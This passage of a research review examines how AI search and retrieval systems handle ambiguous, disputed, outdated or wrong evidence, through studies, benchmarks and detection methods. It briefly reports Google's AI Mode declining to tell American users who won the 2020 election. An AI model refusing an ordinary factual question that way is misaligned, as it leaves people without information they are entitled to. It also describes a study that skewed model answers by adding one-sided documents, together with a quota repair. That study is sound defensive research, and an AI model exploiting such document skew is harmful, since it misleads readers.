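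The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, 40% of the participants in that group never saw basic income mentioned. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be less than 0.06 standard deviations for them, so passing remarks seem to persuade very little.

For someone who types a contested question into a search box, the social-media test is a better guide than the eight-week result, because that person has already raised the subject. The effect on a whole population depends on how often people ask such questions, and Velez and colleagues' experience suggests that they may not ask them often.

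### Whether chat narrows the search

People's search terms sometimes reflect what they already believe. In another study, Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, and that direction tended to match the person's beliefs, though the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had picked their search term to confirm what they believed.

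*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) suggested that conversation might make people's research more one-sided. In the study, 115 people researched a political topic with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-4, both using the same balanced collection of 47 documents. The share of queries that favoured the person's existing view exceeded the share that went against it by about 1 percentage point with the search engine and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot's answers included references. However, participants made only three or four queries each, and the chatbot did not shift their reported opinions more than the search engine did or make their essays more one-sided.

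A second study compared the neutral chatbot with ones that agreed or disagreed with the user. The surplus of favourable queries was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot and about 16 with the neutral one. With the agreeing chatbot, opinions also moved slightly further in the direction people already leaned, by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral chatbot just missed statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot did little to broaden people's queries. Participants noticed when the chatbot disagreed with them, but those with the agreeing chatbot rated its bias about the same as users of the neutral one did.

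Later studies give only weak evidence that chat itself is to blame. In *When the source is a bot*, the same 16 participants researched a topic with both Google and Bing Chat, and showed similar confirmation bias with each. The study is small and mostly descriptive, so it doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues, but it suggests that some people search selectively whatever the tool. Leung and Urminsky found effects with ordinary Google too. When they randomly assigned people to one of two opposite search terms, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic.

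Changing the system seems to help more than advising the user. In Leung and Urminsky's later studies, prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had limited success. People did update their beliefs when a search engine or chatbot returned broader results. This suggests many people will take account of opposing evidence if the system shows it to them.

### Four possible harms

**Acting on the wrong reading.** If a question is ambiguous, the reader may use an answer meant for somebody else's question. The experiments above used debated topics, so the case for this harm rests on argument and examples. Aral and colleagues describe related evidence from two randomised experiments. Compared with ordinary search, language-model search let people finish in half the time with about the same accuracy when the model was right, but people relied on it too much when it was wrong. An answer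 to the wrong reading is hardest to notice when it looks plausible. For example, someone who wants the cinema release date of the first Harry Potter film but reads the date of its premiere has nothing to alert them to the mistake.

Researchers have measured how often answers omit a side and how far opinions move, but the opinion experiments did not establish whether readers learned that informed people disagree. Sharma and colleagues found that people overlook bias in their own favour, which suggests that many readers would not learn this. Readers also tend to stop at the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people were more likely to end their browsing session after a page with an AI Overview than after one without, though it could not show that the overview caused this.

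**Not seeing what selected the view.** ReliabilityRAG's tie-break in favour of the top-ranked document, for example, would leave no trace in the reply. Several studies have documented how little of the selection is visible in commercial systems:

- *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined four platforms and found that some claims relied on search results the answer never cited.
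- *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covered 55,393 trending queries. Nearly 30% of the sites that the overviews cited did not appear among the ordinary results for the same queries.
- Aral and colleagues found that AI answers to Covid queries went from 1% of those queries in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The answers showed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

Even on a settled question, users may be unable to tell why they got a particular reply. In October 2026, Google's search chatbot, AI Mode, declined to tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026) recounts in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that it answered correctly for journalists connecting through other countries. Google blamed a technical gap, but nobody outside the company could check that explanation.

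It is less certain that this secrecy itself harms readers. Ordinary search engines also hide their ranking rules, and *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* concludes that a biased ranking appears able to shift opinions too. But a list of links at least leaves the lower-ranked pages in view.

If millions of people read different pages, their mistakes may partly cancel out, but if they all read one summary, they will make the same mistake. This argument resembles Condorcet's. Aral and colleagues found lower variety, which supports the premise, but they did not measure any effect on public opinion.

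Some evidence also suggests that the choice is less uniform than the argument assumes. Grossman and colleagues found that generative search gave inconsistent responses to queries with the same intent. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found an overlap of only 0.034 between the sites cited in Google's Chinese and English overviews, where 1 would mean identical lists. Different sources can still lead to similar answers, however. If a system follows the wording of the question, supporters and opponents of a bottled-water ban may receive opposite reports. That could entrench their disagreement, which is a different problem from everyone making the same mistake.

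### Whether readers want one short answer

Designers can reply that people use these systems to get a quick answer, not a survey of the literature. There is good evidence that people like the convenience. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people used both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing search for 24 tasks. With Bing Chat, they were more satisfied on every task, felt more successful and put in less effort, but performed no better.

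These studies compared chat with lists of links, so they don't show that people prefer a one-sided answer to an equally short one that mentions a dispute. Perplexity's results in DeepTRACE also show that an answer's length doesn't determine whether it is balanced. Aral and colleagues recommend marking claims that reputable sources dispute, and report that similar lightweight warnings have reduced over-reliance without slowing people down.

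Trust is a poor measure of whether an answer has served its reader. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references increased trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes similar research in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking those sources helped people judge when to rely on the system, but they still sometimes relied on it too much. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), the answers people found more helpful often had more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations.

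People check fewer citations when a question matches their own view, which is when they are most likely to miss the other side. In the user study in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, participants clicked an average of 0.48 citations for these questions and 1.72 for questions that went against their view. Some participants did object to one-sided answers after using the systems for a while. One said, "Just picking the most common answers is not always helpful."

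## Retrieving evidence for each view and grouping it

An answer system can present only the views it has retrieved or that its model learned in training. Ordinary search scores each page against the question without comparing it to the other results, so the top five pages can easily all take the same side.

In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,200 debatable questions, each with two or more opposing perspectives. They tested several search methods and checked whether each search method's top five passages covered every perspective. The best combination of search method and document collection covered them all for only about 40% of the questions.

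The collections usually contained the missing passages. When the researchers pooled the top 100 results from most of the methods, the results from a large collection of web pages covered every perspective for 89% of the questions, and those from Wikipedia did so for 63%. When the top five passages covered only one side, it was usually the side answering yes.

### Result diversification

Search engineers have long had a remedy for repetitive results, known as result diversification. A standard version, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks documents one at a time. At each step it gives every remaining document d a score and takes the highest:

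score(d) = λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

Here q is the question, s stands for each document already chosen, and Sim measures how similar two texts are. The first term raises a document's score for relevance to the question, and the second lowers it for similarity to the closest document already chosen. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. When λ = 1, the method is ordinary relevance ranking.

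Sim mostly measures topic and wording, so MMR can pass over a page that takes the opposing view. Suppose the system has already chosen a page that cites a survey to argue that unlimited vacation benefits employees. One remaining page uses the same survey to argue the opposite, with relevance 0.78 and similarity 0.70 to the chosen page. Another also argues in favour, but from hiring figures, with relevance 0.80 and similarity 0.50. At λ = 0.5, the opposing page scores 0.39 − 0.35 = 0.04 and the second favourable page scores 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so MMR selects the favourable page because it is worded differently from the first.

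In Chen and Choi's tests, MMR improved coverage in only four of eight combinations of search method and collection. The largest gain was 3 percentage points, from 30.6% to 33.6% of questions. MMR also lowered the share of relevant passages in all eight combinations.

### Searching for each side

A more direct approach is to run one search for each position. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several possible perspectives on a question, searched with each one, and took the top results from each search in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations they tested, but the gains were again modest, and one weak search method did much worse.

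This can work because search results tend to favor the position that the query favors. When the researchers used a statement of one position as the query, the results shifted towards that position. A user who writes a slanted query therefore gets slanted results, but a system can use the same tendency to retrieve evidence for each side. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) does this with paired instructions, such as "Retrieve arguments in favor of" and "Retrieve arguments against". For an ambiguous question, the system can instead run one search per reading, for example by adding "basketball" to one query about Michael Jordan and "professor" to the other.

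Opposed searches will find something on both sides of almost any question, including whether the Earth is flat, so the number of pages found for each view reflects the searches more than the evidence. It seems safer to use a neutral search to judge how the evidence divides, and opposed searches to find better statements of each view.

### How one-sided documents shift answers

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far the mix of documents can move an answer when none of them is false. The study used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added documents that argued for one side only, all in favour in one test and all against in another. Human reviewers examined 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim, so a filter for false statements would have no basis for removing them.

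A separate model labelled each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels to get a score. With no documents added, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.04. When the added documents made up an average of 6.4% of the debate documents on a topic, the score moved to +0.12 or −0.13, depending on which side they supported. At 18.9%, it moved to +0.37 or −0.33. If no answer were neutral, +0.37 would mean that about 69% of the answers were in favour and 31% against.

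The 18.9% figure understates the size of the intervention. About a third of the documents the model received were added ones, averaging 1.7 of the five per question in the favourable test and 1.4 in the unfavourable test.

Yang and colleagues apply their repair between the search and the writing. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document, going down to rank 50 if the top 20 don't fill every place. The model also receives a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The researchers tested four more models at the 18.9% level, and the table gives the stance scores for all five models before and after the repair.

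| Model | Favourable documents added: before → after | Unfavourable documents added: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.37 → +0.02 | −0.33 → +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.37 → +0.06 | −0.42 → −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.32 → +0.05 | −0.10 → +0.02 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.44 → +0.05 | −0.35 → −0.01 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.50 → +0.06 | −0.31 → +0.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the quota. At the two highest levels, the quota alone reduced Claude's lean by 0.19 to 0.29, while the instruction alone reduced it by 0.02 to 0.13. An instruction can't supply documents that the search left out. At the lowest level, the improvement from using both was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

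The quota also beat MMR when the added documents were unfavourable: the score was +0.04 with the quota and −0.15 with MMR. MMR had included slightly fewer of the added documents (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99), so the balance among all five documents mattered more than the number of added ones. When the added documents were favourable, the difference between the two methods was too small to be clear.

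The repair seems to do little harm when nobody has added anything. A model's rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, while accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two human raters also preferred the coverage of the repaired answers. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write the answer.

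A stance score near zero doesn't show that each answer is balanced. A system that gave a flat yes to half the questions and a flat no to the rest would also score zero. The better coverage ratings suggest this didn't happen, but that comparison used no added documents.

### Where the quota fails

Sometimes the search finds no document to fill a place. For a question about selling birth control without a prescription, 11 of the top 20 documents were in favour, nine were against and none were neutral. The system searched down to rank 50 and still found no neutral document, so it filled the empty place with a third document in favour, and the answer stayed in favour. This happened in 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics.

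Misclassification was more common. The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five selected documents in 30% of the questions with favourable documents added and 23% of those with unfavourable ones. Its worst errors came from documents that support one thing by attacking another. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by condemning online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposed to the machines. According to the labels, the system had selected two documents on each side, but it had actually selected four in favour and none against. The number of added documents reaching the model rose from three to four.

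Setting a quota also requires knowing the two sides in advance. A classifier can label pages as for or against unlimited vacation, but those labels don't apply to the question of when Michael Jordan was born. A more general method would have to find the groups from the documents themselves.

### Published methods that group documents

Several systems already group documents, but most do so to choose one side. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), Astute RAG sorts documents into consistent and conflicting groups and selects the most reliable group. *ArbGraph* (2026) draws a graph of which claims support or contradict each other and uses it to decide between them before the model writes. ArgRAG also uses a graph of arguments, but when *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) adapted it to weight every document equally, the method reduced to choosing the answer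 with the most votes.

*CORG* (Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to report every answer. The system uses GPT-4 to label how retrieved documents relate to one another. For the question "How many episodes does The Simpsons have?", two pages contradict each other if one gives 22 for season 2 and the other gives 18 for the same season. A page giving 20 for season 5 contradicts neither, because it is about a different season. A second page giving 20 for season 5 is a duplicate, and a page giving 20 without naming a season is ambiguous.

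CORG keeps one page from each set of duplicates and replaces vague pages with specific ones where it can. It puts contradictory pages into separate groups and spreads the rest evenly among the groups. The model writes an answer from each group, and the system combines the answers, with citations. For example, a reader would learn that season 2 of a show has 18 or 22 episodes, depending on the source, and that season 5 has 20.

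CORG's groups are therefore batches for the model to read, and one batch can deliberately mix pages about different seasons. Lee and colleagues scored each response by having another model try to answer the more specific questions from it. With GPT-4o on one set of ambiguous questions, grouping similar pages together scored only 11, compared with 26 for random grouping, 31 for CORG and 32 for reading each page separately, which needed more computation than CORG. The researchers supplied relevant documents, many of them written by GPT-4, so the results don't show how these methods perform when search fails to find relevant pages.

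Two features make CORG less suitable for contested questions. The first is a shortcut that saves comparisons. If documents 1 and 2 contradict each other, the system gives document 2 the same relations to the remaining documents as document 1. That is sensible for working out which season a page is about. But suppose document 1 says yes and documents 2 and 3 say no. Document 1 contradicts document 3, so the shortcut, taken literally, would record a contradiction between documents 2 and 3, even though they agree. The second is that CORG counts two independent studies with the same result as duplicates, just like two copies of one press release.

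Reading documents separately can also produce wrong candidate answers, which should not get a group. In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small model read 200 passages per question, one at a time, on questions with many correct answers. The model found 70% of the correct answers, but only 10% of the answers it gave were correct. The researchers then had a model check each candidate against further passages. After this check, 31% of the answers given were correct, but the share of correct answers found fell to 60%. A system looking for views could run a similar check on each candidate view before giving it a group.

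*Rashomon Memory* (2026) is closer to what split evidence requires. When perspectives conflict, it graphs which ones challenge which and shows the user the grounds. However, it organises an AI agent's own records, such as different assessments of whether a contract renewal succeeded, and does not search the web.

### A detector for split evidence

Shen and colleagues suggest an extension that would detect several large, highly ranked sets of consistent documents, but there seems to be no published implementation of it. The version constructed below combines their contradiction graph with a few additional rules. Nobody has tested it, and its thresholds are illustrative.

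1. The model answers from each document separately, and the system drops irrelevant documents and counts copies once.
2. The system tests every pair of answers for contradiction and draws the graph. It sets aside documents with no lines, because they contradict nothing.
3. Among the rest, it lists every independent set that cannot be enlarged, meaning that any further document would contradict one already in the set.
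4. It takes the set with the highest total weight and merges into it every set that is nearly the same, here meaning that the two share more than half of the smaller one's documents. It then does the same with the heaviest set left, until none remains.
5. It compares the two heaviest groups, counting only documents that belong to one and not the other. If the runner-up has at least half the leader's weight, it flags the evidence as split.

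Step 3 matters because looking only for the largest set would miss smaller views. Of the ten pages on Michael Jordan's birth year, five give 1963, four give 1956 and one gives 1998. The 1963 set is the largest, but the detector lists all three because none can be enlarged. With equal weights, 1956 has 80% as much support as 1963, which triggers the flag, while 1998 has 20%, which does not.

The list stays short enough to check. Ten documents can produce at most 36 such sets, and twenty can produce at most 1,458. Most real graphs should produce far fewer.

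### What to do with neutral documents

To see why step 2 sets documents aside, suppose documents 9 and 10 of the ten vacation pages in the earlier example were neutral instead, perhaps because they only explain how such policies work. Documents 1, 3, 4 and 7 still support a yes answer, and 2, 5, 6 and 8 support a no.

The neutral documents don't contradict any other document, so they fit in either group. Without step 2, the system would find the sets {1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10} and {2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10}, and each answer would seem to have six supporting documents when it has four. ReliabilityRAG's rank weights count each document 0.9 times as much as the one above it, which gives "yes" a weight of 3.07 and "no" a weight of 2.62. Because "no" has 85% of the weight of "yes", the detector flags the evidence as split.

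Counting the neutral documents would raise this figure only to 89%, but doing so can change the result when one side is much stronger. If documents 1 to 4 support "yes", document 5 supports "no" and the rest are neutral, the "no" side has 19% of the weight of the "yes" side. Adding the five neutral documents to both sides would raise that to 52% and wrongly trigger the flag.

*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) applies a similar rule when it scores sets of documents for conflict. If fewer than two documents make a comparable statement about the same fact, it records that the test does not apply rather than giving a high score for consistency. A page that contradicts nothing may be about something else. Neutral pages can still help the model that writes the answer, as in Yang and colleagues' quota, but they shouldn't count as votes.

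### How errors create and hide groups

Contradiction tests make enough mistakes that an error-free graph will be rare. Shen and colleagues report that their inference model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. At the lower error rates in their simulations (20% of real contradictions missed, 5% of other pairs wrongly flagged), the vacation graph would on average lack about three of its 16 real lines and contain one or two false ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all 16 is about 3%.

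A false line can split one view in two. If the test wrongly marks documents 1 and 3 as contradictory, the "yes" documents form two sets, {1, 4, 7} and {3, 4, 7}. Step 4 merges these sets because they share two of their three documents. ReliabilityRAG has no merging step, so this single error would reverse its answer. Counting neutral documents, the "no" set would be its largest, with six documents against five in each "yes" set.

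If the test misses a contradiction, documents from opposing sides can end up in the same set. For example, if it misses the contradiction between documents 7 and 8, those two form an extra set, though one too light to matter. Missing three contradictions can cause a bigger problem. If the test misses those between 4 and 8, 7 and 8, and 5 and 7, two extra sets appear, {4, 7, 8} and {5, 7, 8}. The first overlaps heavily with "yes", the second with "no", and the two overlap with each other. A program that merged all sets connected by a chain of overlaps would put all four into one group and report no dispute. To avoid this, step 4 compares each set only with the heaviest one. It would still find two groups here, and documents 7 and 8 would count for neither because they end up in both.

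Errors that occur together are harder to repair. Suppose the model answers "it depends" from documents 5, 6 and 8, and the test treats all three as neutral. Only document 2 still supports "no", with 29% of the leader's weight, and the detector finds no split. Cautious pages, which may be the best, are the most likely to be lost this way.

Replacing the inference model with a larger language model may help. Chen and Choi tested whether several models could tell if a passage contained a given perspective. People found the perspective in 16.8% of the test pairs, but an inference model with 11 billion parameters found it in only 7.2%. That model scored 38.5 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 67.8, close to the 65.8 of a second human annotator. The inference model was still 85% accurate, because most passages did not contain the perspective they were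 paired with. The test used whole passages, and comparing short answers should be easier. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) uses a language model to list the contradictory pairs directly and describe each conflict.

### Counting copies as one source

Five pages that repeat one press release should count as one source. Database researchers have studied for years how to detect such copying as part of truth discovery, the task of deciding which of several conflicting values to believe.

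Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give an example in *Data Fusion* with five sources that list where five researchers work. The first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, which is wrong about three of the researchers. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for those three, because each of the third source's mistakes gets three votes.

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. A question usually has only one right answer, which good sources often reach independently, but it has many wrong ones, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, they will both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from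 the other, the figures are about 77% and 16%. A shared correct answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared mistake multiplies them by about 40.

Dong and colleagues then count only the part of each vote that is probably independent. They take the sources in order and multiply each one's vote by the probability that it did not copy this answer from any earlier source. If five pages certainly copy from one another and copiers take 80% of their content, the first page counts as 1, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. The total is 1.25 votes, or exactly one if copiers take all their content.

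The researchers tested this on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. The figure was 79% when the researchers allowed for differences in the bookstores' accuracy, 83% when they allowed for copying, and 87% when they did both. Being copied often was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied bookstores was right 58% of the time.

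This method is hard to apply to a single web search. It needs many entries from each source, but a page about unlimited vacation may supply only one answer. It also assumes that each question has one true answer. On a contested question, honest sources on the side judged wrong would seem to share many "mistakes", and the method could treat them as copies of each other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. It also notes that sources can copy through intermediaries or all draw on the same original.

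*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes another sign of copying, which helps identify sources that copy only part of their content. If a source's accuracy on the entries it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest, it probably copied the shared entries. But this also requires a long record for each source.

For web pages, comparing the text is more practical. Nearly identical paragraphs suggest a press release or a syndicated article, and the detector can count such pages as one. But this check misses reworded copies. Yang and colleagues found no near-duplicates among their 588 added documents, even though all the documents added to the same side of a topic argued for the same position. A system would also have to follow citations, so that three articles about one survey count as one piece of evidence even if they describe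 it differently.

The result can change whether the detector flags a split. If documents 1, 3, 4 and 7 all repeat one company's press release, "yes" has a single source with a weight of 1.00. "No" still has a weight of 2.62, so "yes" falls to 38% of that and the detector no longer flags a split.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Sources also differ in quality, and search rank is only a rough guide to it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates quality without human fact-checkers. It starts by giving every source equal weight and collects their answers to a large set of factual questions. For each question, it selects the answer with the most support. It then scores each source by how often it gave the selected answer, ignoring questions the source didn't answer, and repeats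 the vote with more weight for higher-scoring sources until the weights settle.

The weight of a source is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is its estimated reliability. In one of the researchers' examples, six sources are asked when a television series returned. Two give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. A simple vote selects 2018. But the two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their combined weight is 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48. The source for 2017 has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote selects 2017, which is correct.

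RA-RAG also did reasonably well on real sources. Hwang and colleagues used it to check claims by two politicians and one social media account against news results. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated 16.5% of one politician's claims true, and RA-RAG estimated 17.5%. It estimated 54% for the other politician and 66% for the account, against actual figures of 61% and 74%. RA-RAG judged each claim true or false, so the test is little evidence of how it would handle disputes that fact-checkers can't settle.

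These estimates could replace rank in the detector, which would then multiply each document's weight by the independent fraction of its vote. Dong and colleagues combine accuracy and copying in a similar way. A single careful review could then outweigh several poor pages, which is impossible when documents are only counted.

On contested questions, however, estimating reliability from agreement brings back the majority assumption. Suppose ten honest sources split six to four on every question in the set. In the first round, the six match the winning answer every time and the four never do. The six therefore get an estimated reliability of 1 and a weight of 9, while the four get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Later rounds don't change these values, so the system counts support from the four honest sources as evidence against an answer. Copying has a similar effect, because a source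 with many imitators will usually agree with the majority.

It would make more sense to estimate reliability on settled questions and then apply the result to disputed ones. This assumes that a site's record on settled questions helps predict its reliability on disputed ones, but a site that reports sports results correctly may still be careless about labour economics. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

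## Telling ambiguity, dispute, outdated information and error apart

A detector for split evidence flags when two well-supported groups of documents contradict each other, but the right reply depends on why they disagree. Michael Jordan's birth year is ambiguous because different men share the name, so the reply should give two dates and say which man each belongs to. On a disputed topic such as unlimited vacation, it should describe both sides. If one group is out of date, the reply should give the newer answer, and if one group is wrong, it should leave out that group's answer.

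Measuring how strongly documents disagree doesn't reveal whether the cause is ambiguity, dispute, outdated information or error. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses the amount of conflict to choose between a direct answer, an answer that explains the disagreement, and no answer. It merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and then uses a small model to score how much each passage supports each answer. The conflict between two passages is the sum of the products of their support for different answers. If one passage gives 0.8 of its support to 1963 and another gives 0.8 to 1956, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The conflict is also 0.64 if, on a question about unlimited vacation, one passage gives 0.8 to "yes" and another gives 0.8 to "no", although the two questions need different replies.

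### The five categories of CONFLICTS

CONFLICTS, a benchmark from Google Research and Bar-Ilan University, is the main attempt to sort disagreements by cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) defines five categories and the expected reply for each.

| Category | Example | What the sources give | Expected reply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | One direct answer with no sign of doubt | 161 |
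| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; driving is faster for US commuters | The answers combined, not framed as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; other sources advise against it | A neutral summary of the debate | 115 |
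| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | The newest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | The correct date, ignoring the wrong source | 5 |

"Misinformation" here includes innocent mistakes. The wrong date for *Prison Break* is the day the season ended.

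The annotators separated complementary information from disputes by asking whether one person could plausibly agree with all the answers. Two birth years for Michael Jordan are complementary because they belong to different men. Answers that fasting is good for a particular patient and that it is bad for them are a dispute, since one person couldn't plausibly accept both.

The complementary category therefore includes both ambiguous questions and questions with several answers that belong in one list. Lee and colleagues use a related test to separate the two. They ask whether a single response could include both answers without making either one incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. The filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film pass both tests. Jordan's two birth years pass the first but would fail the second, because the professor's birth year is irrelevant to someone asking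 about the basketball player.

If nobody could accept all the answers at once, the cause may still be a dispute, a change over time or a mistake. Checking whether each source was right when it was written helps tell these apart. A page that counted 35 countries may have been right at the time, but one that gave 30 May as the premiere date was always wrong. If neither age nor error explains the difference, and informed sources support both answers, the question is disputed.

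### How the researchers built the benchmark

Cattan and colleagues took their questions from existing collections. Their benchmark has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question. The largest share, 162, came from Wan and colleagues' disputed questions, including the one about unlimited vacation. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question separately and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators could choose "other" if no category fitted, but they never did.

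The benchmark is a poor test of how systems handle errors, because it contains only five cases of misinformation. The researchers think false pages are rare in the top ten results because search engines try to demote them. They also caution that the mix of categories reflects their choice of questions, not how often each category occurs in search. Annotators found some kind of conflict in 65% of the questions, but the rate in ordinary searches could be different.

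### How well models name the category

In the original tests, five models named the correct category for 53% to 65% of the questions. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Newer models do somewhat better. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the questions, and it scored 70.0%. The best of the original models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.3% on the same questions. Giving the newer model more time to reason lowered its score to 66.7%.

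People don't always agree on the category either. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers assigned each of 943 examples to one of the same five categories, and they agreed on 83% of them. Both could see a suggested label, which probably raised their agreement. A score of 70% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks.

Sorting can also be cheap. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The models scored between 50% and 67%, took less than a second per question and cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions. When the researchers sent the quarter of questions on which each model was least confident to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

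The one-person test was hard for models to apply. Khatri and colleagues replaced the single choice among five categories with a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at once. On that last point, one decision model, Jev 1.13, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary questions and 0.69 for contested ones. As a result, it labelled 89 of the 102 contested questions as complementary. All 11 models were less accurate with the series than with the single choice.

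A likely reason is that almost any conflicting answers can be made compatible by adding "it depends". The benchmark's own examples show how hard the two categories are to tell apart. Its instructions class the question about public transportation as complementary because the answer depends on the city and the time of day. They class "Is online learning as effective as traditional classroom learning?" as a conflict of opinion, although that answer surely depends on the student and the subject.

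Because natural errors were so scarce, Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions without a conflict and, for each one, changed the correct answer in one search result to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered cases as misinformation, compared with 3% of the unaltered ones. It reported some kind of conflict in 72% of the altered cases, so it often detected a conflict but misidentified the cause.

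### Whether naming the category improves the answer

Cattan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the category improves the reply. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning on, replied in the expected way.

| Category | Default | Model names the category first | Model receives the true category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
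| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Default replies did by far the worst on contested questions, which also improved the most. In the 40 failures the researchers examined, replies to contested questions gave only one view or leaned strongly towards one. Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed most of these failures. On questions with a single correct answer, the default replies included it about 91% of the time, and the search results supported 96% of their factual sentences.

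Naming the category first improved replies to contested questions by 37.1 percentage points but worsened replies to questions without a conflict by 3.7 points, because a model that wrongly finds a dispute will hedge on a settled fact. If every bad reply counts equally and the other categories are ignored, the extra step does more good than harm unless questions without a conflict outnumber contested ones by more than ten to one, as they might in everyday searches.

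Later results are less encouraging. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the extra reasoning switched off, 87.9% of the default replies showed the expected behavior across all categories, compared with 65.7% in the original study. Naming the category first raised this to 91.6%. Under a second judging model's ratings, the default scored 91.1% and naming the category made no significant difference. Supplying the true category still helped under both models' ratings.

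The share of default replies that fail therefore depends heavily on who grades them. The 36.2% figure for contested questions is good evidence of a weakness, but not a reliable failure rate. In the repeat experiment, the description of each category also told the model how to reply, and the judge then checked whether it had done so. Some of the benefit may come from that instruction rather than from understanding the conflict.

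After identifying why sources disagree, a model still has to respond appropriately. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models on conflicting records about a user and found that they recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their confidence or asked for clarification. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the right answer when sources disagreed. GPT-5 did so in 68% of conflicts caused by the passage of time and 62% of those caused by misinformation, compared with 66% and 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

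### Two systems that use the category

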